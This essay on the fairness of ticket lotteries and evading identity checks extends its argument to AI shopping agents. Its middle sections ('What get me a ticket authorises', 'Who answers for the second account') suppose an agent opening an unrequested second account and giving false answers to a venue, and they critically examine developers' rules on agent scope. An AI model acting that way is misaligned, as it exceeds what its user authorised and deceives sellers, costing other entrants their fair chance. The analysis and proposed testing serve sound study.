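### Does an unfair check excuse evasion?

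Samira is a refugee with no passport, but the hall accepts only passports as identification. She enters the ticket lottery once, using a false passport number, and intends to use the ticket herself.

Like "Jane Miller", she has deceived the hall but taken only the chance she was due, so the other entrants have no complaint. But if she uses her cousin's passport number without asking him, she may block his entry, and the hall's unfairness to her doesn't excuse that.

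The hall's unfair treatment of Samira doesn't justify her entering ten times. The rule deprived her of one chance, and she would be taking the other nine from people who had nothing to do with it. Some of them may also have no passport, and have stayed out of the draw because they believed what the hall told them.

Greg has a passport but thinks it's none of the hall's business. He also enters once, under a false name. The other entrants' chances are the same as if he had used his own, so he hasn't taken anything from them. But the draw is fair only because most people have put up with showing their documents, and Greg benefits without doing his part. The other entrants can complain about that, but they can't make the same complaint about Samira, because she couldn't have done her part. Greg's refusal would look much better if the hall were asking for something outrageous, such as everyone's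 medical records, and his false name would look much better if the tickets were for something he badly needed.

Both of them could have asked the hall to change its rule first. Such requests can work. DHS received 510 comments on its plans for H-1B registration, and some of them led it to accept travel documents. But more than four months passed between the proposal and the rule taking effect, and a concert may sell out next week. Where there is no time to object, or the organiser ignores objections, someone the check wrongly shuts out has a good excuse for getting in once.

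The hall's rule is unfair to people like Samira, as a broker with 50 accounts might point out, but the broker's extra accounts don't let any of them in. If she does manage to enter, those accounts reduce her chances along with everyone else's.

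## What changes when AI agents make the entries

A broker with 50 accounts needs people or special software to run them. An AI agent, a program built on a language model that can use websites on someone's behalf, makes running them much easier. It can find a sale, wait in an online queue all night, fill in the form and pay.

A fan might send one agent to buy one ticket, an evader might send 50 agents that each pose as a different customer, and a company might run agents for 500 clients who all want to go. The venue may not be able to tell the evader's agents from the company's, but other fans have far more reason to object to the evader's.

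### One fan with one agent

Suppose the hall sells its 100 tickets first come, first served, with a limit of two per person. Of the 1,000 people who want to go, 60 have agents that can complete an order in a few seconds. Fifty of them get two tickets each. The tickets are gone before the other 940 people can finish typing, although nobody has exceeded the limit or given a false name.

The woman with the alarm clock now loses out. The agents' owners could tell her they did what she used to do, with better equipment. Like her, each of them took no more than one customer's allowance, so in that sense they are still competing harder.

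But she lost some sleep when she set the alarm clock. Shaddy and Shah's studies suggest that people accept queues partly because waiting shows how much someone wants the good. An agent's owner can type an instruction in ten seconds and go to bed while the agent waits in twenty queues at once. Using an agent this way is more like hiring someone to stand in line, which keeps to the limit but spares the buyer the wait.

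Agents may also favour people with money, at least for now. In November 2026, ChatGPT's agents gained a way to pay for purchases, called ChatGPT Wallet, according to OpenAI's release notes (*Mga note ng pag-release*). At first only US subscribers to the Pro plan could get it.

The 940 still have little reason to blame the agents' owners, who did what the rules allowed. They have more reason to blame the hall if it knows that agents win its sales and still sells to whoever is fastest. If the hall had banned agents to give people who type their own entries a chance, an owner who used one anyway would be taking advantage of everyone who obeyed. And if the form asked buyers to confirm that no software was filling it in, the agent would have to give a false answer to complete the purchase.

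In a draw, the agent's speed gives no advantage, and its owner has the same one-in-ten chance as everybody else. Agents could still change draws by making it almost effortless to enter. Suppose 9,000 mildly curious people tell their agents to enter every draw in town, joining the hall's 1,000 keen fans. Each of the 10,000 entries now has a 1% chance. If the curious winners all turn down their tickets when they have to pay, and the hall goes on to the next name on its list, each fan's chance returns to 10%. It stays at 1% if the curious winners buy the tickets to resell. Nobody has entered twice, so the hall would need another rule to deal with this, such as making winners use their own tickets.

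### One evader with fifty agents

One evader's 50 agents don't count as 50 entrants, because none of them will attend the concert. Their 50 entries lower everyone else's chance of winning to 9.53%, the same as if the evader had typed them in.

Agents make each entry cheaper, which leads people to file more entries but doesn't reduce the total waste. If agents cut the cost of an entry from 10 cents to one cent, the 1,000 people in the arms race described earlier would each file about 500 entries instead of 50, and would still spend nearly $5,000 between them.

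Agents save an evader only the labour of making entries. The evader still needs phone numbers and payment cards. Live Nation reports that Ticketmaster already receives 25 million attempts to open an account every day and rejects 99.7% of them as bots or fakes. That leaves about 75,000 new accounts a day, but the figures don't show how many of those are fake or how many of the rejected attempts came from real people.

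An evader who uses AI agents also needs fewer human helpers. The FTC's *EliteEvents Complaint* (2026) alleges that the broker opened some accounts in the names of employees and others it had recruited to buy tickets. Those people could have refused, but an AI agent's refusal depends on whether its developer has trained it to refuse.

Each of the 50 agents might truthfully tell the hall that it is an AI agent acting for a real customer, and the hall would still conclude that it had 50 customers. If no agent knows about the other 49, it is hard to say that any of them has deceived the hall, but the evader who set them up clearly has. Live Nation's *Terms of Use* forbid customers to conceal their identity by using several email addresses "or by any other means", which covers the evader whether a person or an agent makes the entries.

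### One service with 500 clients

If a service enters 500 real clients in the draw once each, it is representing 500 entrants, whether clerks or AI agents fill in the forms. A queue sale is a harder case, because the service may have to choose among its clients.

Suppose two clients, Leila and Oscar, want the last ticket. A human buyer who had promised to do their best for both would have a conflict of interest, since helping Leila would hurt Oscar. Software can at least give each client a separate agent. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, discusses a similar case, in which Claude negotiates for one person with an AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude, that acts for someone else. It says Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. On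 that model, Leila's agent can compete with Oscar's for the ticket, and neither client has grounds to complain about losing.

This works only if the hall decides who gets the ticket. If the service submits its clients' orders one at a time, whoever set the sequence has already chosen between Leila and Oscar. A service fast enough to buy all 100 tickets for its 500 clients has in effect taken over the hall's job of deciding who gets one. If the clients have equal claims, the service should draw lots among them for the same reasons that the hall should. If it gives priority to clients who pay an extra $50, they pay $70 for a $20 ticket, and the service collects the money that the hall chose not to charge.

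The service could do something similar in a draw. With 500 clients among 1,500 entrants, it can expect to win about 33 tickets. If it can move tickets between clients, it can give them all to 50 clients who have paid for priority. Each of those 50 then has about a 67% chance of getting a ticket, and the other 450 get nothing. This doesn't change the chances of the 1,000 entrants outside the service. But the 450 have in effect entered on behalf of the 50, and they have a serious complaint unless the service told them so before they signed up. The hall can prevent this by tying each ticket to a name.

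### What "get me a ticket" authorises

Leila tells her agent to get her a ticket in the hall's draw and goes to bed. The agent could enter her once, or it could open a second account, which she didn't forbid, and nearly double her chances.

Leila didn't forbid the agent to open a second account, but she didn't forbid it to steal a ticket either. Someone who asks a friend to pick up some milk assumes the friend will pay for it, and short instructions to an agent rest on similar assumptions. The second account might not help Leila anyway, since the hall could cancel both entries.

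OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires an agent to work within a scope that it and the user both understand, covering which intermediate goals it may pursue, what it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. The agent may not exceed this scope even when doing so seems best for the user. OpenAI also prohibits deception, acquiring resources and creating further agents unless the instructions explicitly authorise them. *Model Release Notes* compares the agent to a consultant who works from an agreed list of tasks. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that models should fill in details that instructions leave out, while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

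Under these rules, "get me a ticket" doesn't cover opening a second account. But rules about scope mainly protect users from surprises. If Leila tells the agent to open any number of accounts, she has explicitly authorised them, but the other entrants haven't agreed to this. Other parts of OpenAI's rules give the other entrants some protection. Agents should prefer the option that is least disruptive to non-users as well as users, and the rules that no user can override are partly meant to stop models from breaking the law. That may rule out using multiple accounts to buy US concert tickets, but perhaps not to enter a draw that no such law covers.

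Anthropic's rules give more weight to outsiders. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution* compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. Claude should almost never deceive anyone it deals with, and deception includes creating a false impression with technically true statements. Leila therefore couldn't authorise Claude to enter her as Pat Smith.

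Whether Claude should make a second entry under her own name is less clear, because it may not deceive anybody. In that case, Anthropic would have Claude weigh the harms and benefits. One extra entry lowers each other entrant's chance by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its response is more like a policy than a single choice. If 500 of the hall's 1,000 fans use the same model and it enters each of them twice, about 17 of the others miss the concert as a result. Each user can say that her own second entry made hardly any difference, but the developer's decision about how the model should behave produced all 500. So the developer has a stronger reason to rule out second entries than any single user has to avoid one.

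If Leila also wants a ticket for her sister, the agent can tell her about the limit and suggest that her sister enter too. Asking for approval at the checkout is less reliable. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. This should stop an unwanted second purchase, but many draws are free to enter, so there may be no payment to approve. The details OpenAI lists also don't include which account the agent used.

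Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the rules require. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often agents break a purchase limit. A researcher could build a mock ticket site with a limit of one ticket per person, ask agents to buy two, and count how many stop, ask the user, or open another account. Repeating the test with the instruction "do whatever it takes" would show how much that wording changes the results.

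### Who answers for the second account

Suppose Leila's agent opens the second account anyway, and the entry from it wins. She hasn't cheated by Green's definition, because she didn't intend to gain an advantage over anyone. But if she notices two confirmation e-mails and keeps the ticket, she is knowingly profiting from an entry she wasn't allowed to make. She should give it back, much as she would if a friend had given her something that turned out to be stolen.

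Until she finds out, the companies involved are mostly to blame. The developer trained the model, could have foreseen the problem, and is in the best position to fix it for everyone. Another company may have built a ticket-buying app on the developer's model. Anthropic calls such companies operators, and Askell and colleagues write that they take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms. If the operator gave the agent hidden instructions to win by any means, it is more to blame than the developer, though the model should still have refused.

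Leila shares the blame if she told the agent to do whatever it took, because she risked other people's chances. She deserves most of it if she lied to the agent, for instance by saying the second account was for a brother who doesn't exist. Askell and Carlsmith think at least part of the responsibility shifts to a user who gives false context. That seems right, since the agent can't check whether she has a brother.

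They also hold Claude to a higher standard when it acts without instructions. A financial adviser who puts a client's money into bad investments unasked is more to blame than one who does so on the client's orders. The loss to the other 999 entrants is the same whether or not Leila asked for the second account. But if she did ask, she and the companies can both be to blame, and neither is excused because the other is also at fault.

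The US Act on ticket sales applies to any person, with or without bots, so an evader who directs 50 agents can't blame the software. It is less clear how a court would treat a user who didn't know about a second account. Either way, the hall can cancel the extra entry without deciding who was at fault.

### Shops that keep agents out

Some sellers don't want to deal with agents at all. eBay already banned robots and other automated tools that it hadn't approved. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* compares the old wording with a new version, which names buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models, and any system that tries to place orders "without human review". PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* reports that the change was due to take effect on February 20, 2026.

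According to a statement quoted by CX Network, the rules help eBay protect buyers and sellers and apply "appropriate safeguards and usage limits". A ban on agents makes it harder for one buyer to pose as many people. But it also excludes a fan who uses one agent and a service that acts for 500 real clients, though neither exceeds any per-person limit.

eBay doesn't keep out everyone's agents, either. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* reports that agents with prior permission, such as OpenAI's, may still buy, and CX Network mentions an exception for Google's shopping bot. If the last of a rare item goes to someone whose agent has a deal with eBay, a buyer whose own agent eBay turned away could fairly call that uneven.

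If someone uses an AI agent to place an order despite a shop's ban, the shop can complain. If the item is scarce and goes to the fastest buyer, people who obeyed the ban and typed their own orders can complain too. If the shop has plenty of stock, other buyers have no complaint.

### Counting the people behind the agents

A seller could instead admit agents and count the people they act for. It could do this with the "personhood credential" that Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed in *Personhood credentials* (2024), which would let people prove online that they are real without revealing who they are. A trusted body would check each person and give them a single credential.

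World, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, runs a scheme of this kind and has extended it to agents. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes a toolkit, released for testing in March 2026, that lets people verified by World pass proof of their verification to their agents. A website can then tell that an agent is acting for a unique person, but not who that person is. A World spokesperson quoted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, says that one person can run several agents while the website still applies its limits to the person. In the hall's draw, the evader's 50 agents would get one entry between them, and the service's 500 clients would get one each.

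ETHGlobal's *Proof of Human* describes a demonstration shop that sells limited goods by draw. People can enter on its website or send an agent. Either way, the shop's database records a code for the person together with the draw they entered, and refuses a second entry with the same combination. This check works only if each person has the same code whichever way they enter.

In DefiLlama's interview *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the World Foundation engineer argues that ticket sales need a financial cost as well as proof of a unique person. An entry fee might discourage the 9,000 mildly curious people, but it would also discourage some of the poorer fans the hall kept its price low to attract. If the proof of uniqueness is reliable, the hall doesn't need a fee to stop the evader.

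Neither measure stops the broker who pays 500 strangers to enter. Each stranger is a real, unique person, and passing a credential to the broker's agent may be even easier than signing a form in a bar. The hall would still have to check at the door that each ticket holder is the person who entered the lottery.

World's test version also requires people to verify themselves at an Orb, its eye-scanning device. Fans who live far from one, or don't want a company to scan their eyes, are in the same position as fans without a passport. The hall could also accept credentials from two other bodies, but then all three might vouch for the same person, who could enter three times. Accepting them may still be worthwhile, because someone with three entries takes an average of 0.2 of a ticket in total from everyone else, while shutting out 50 fans deprives them of an average of five tickets in total.
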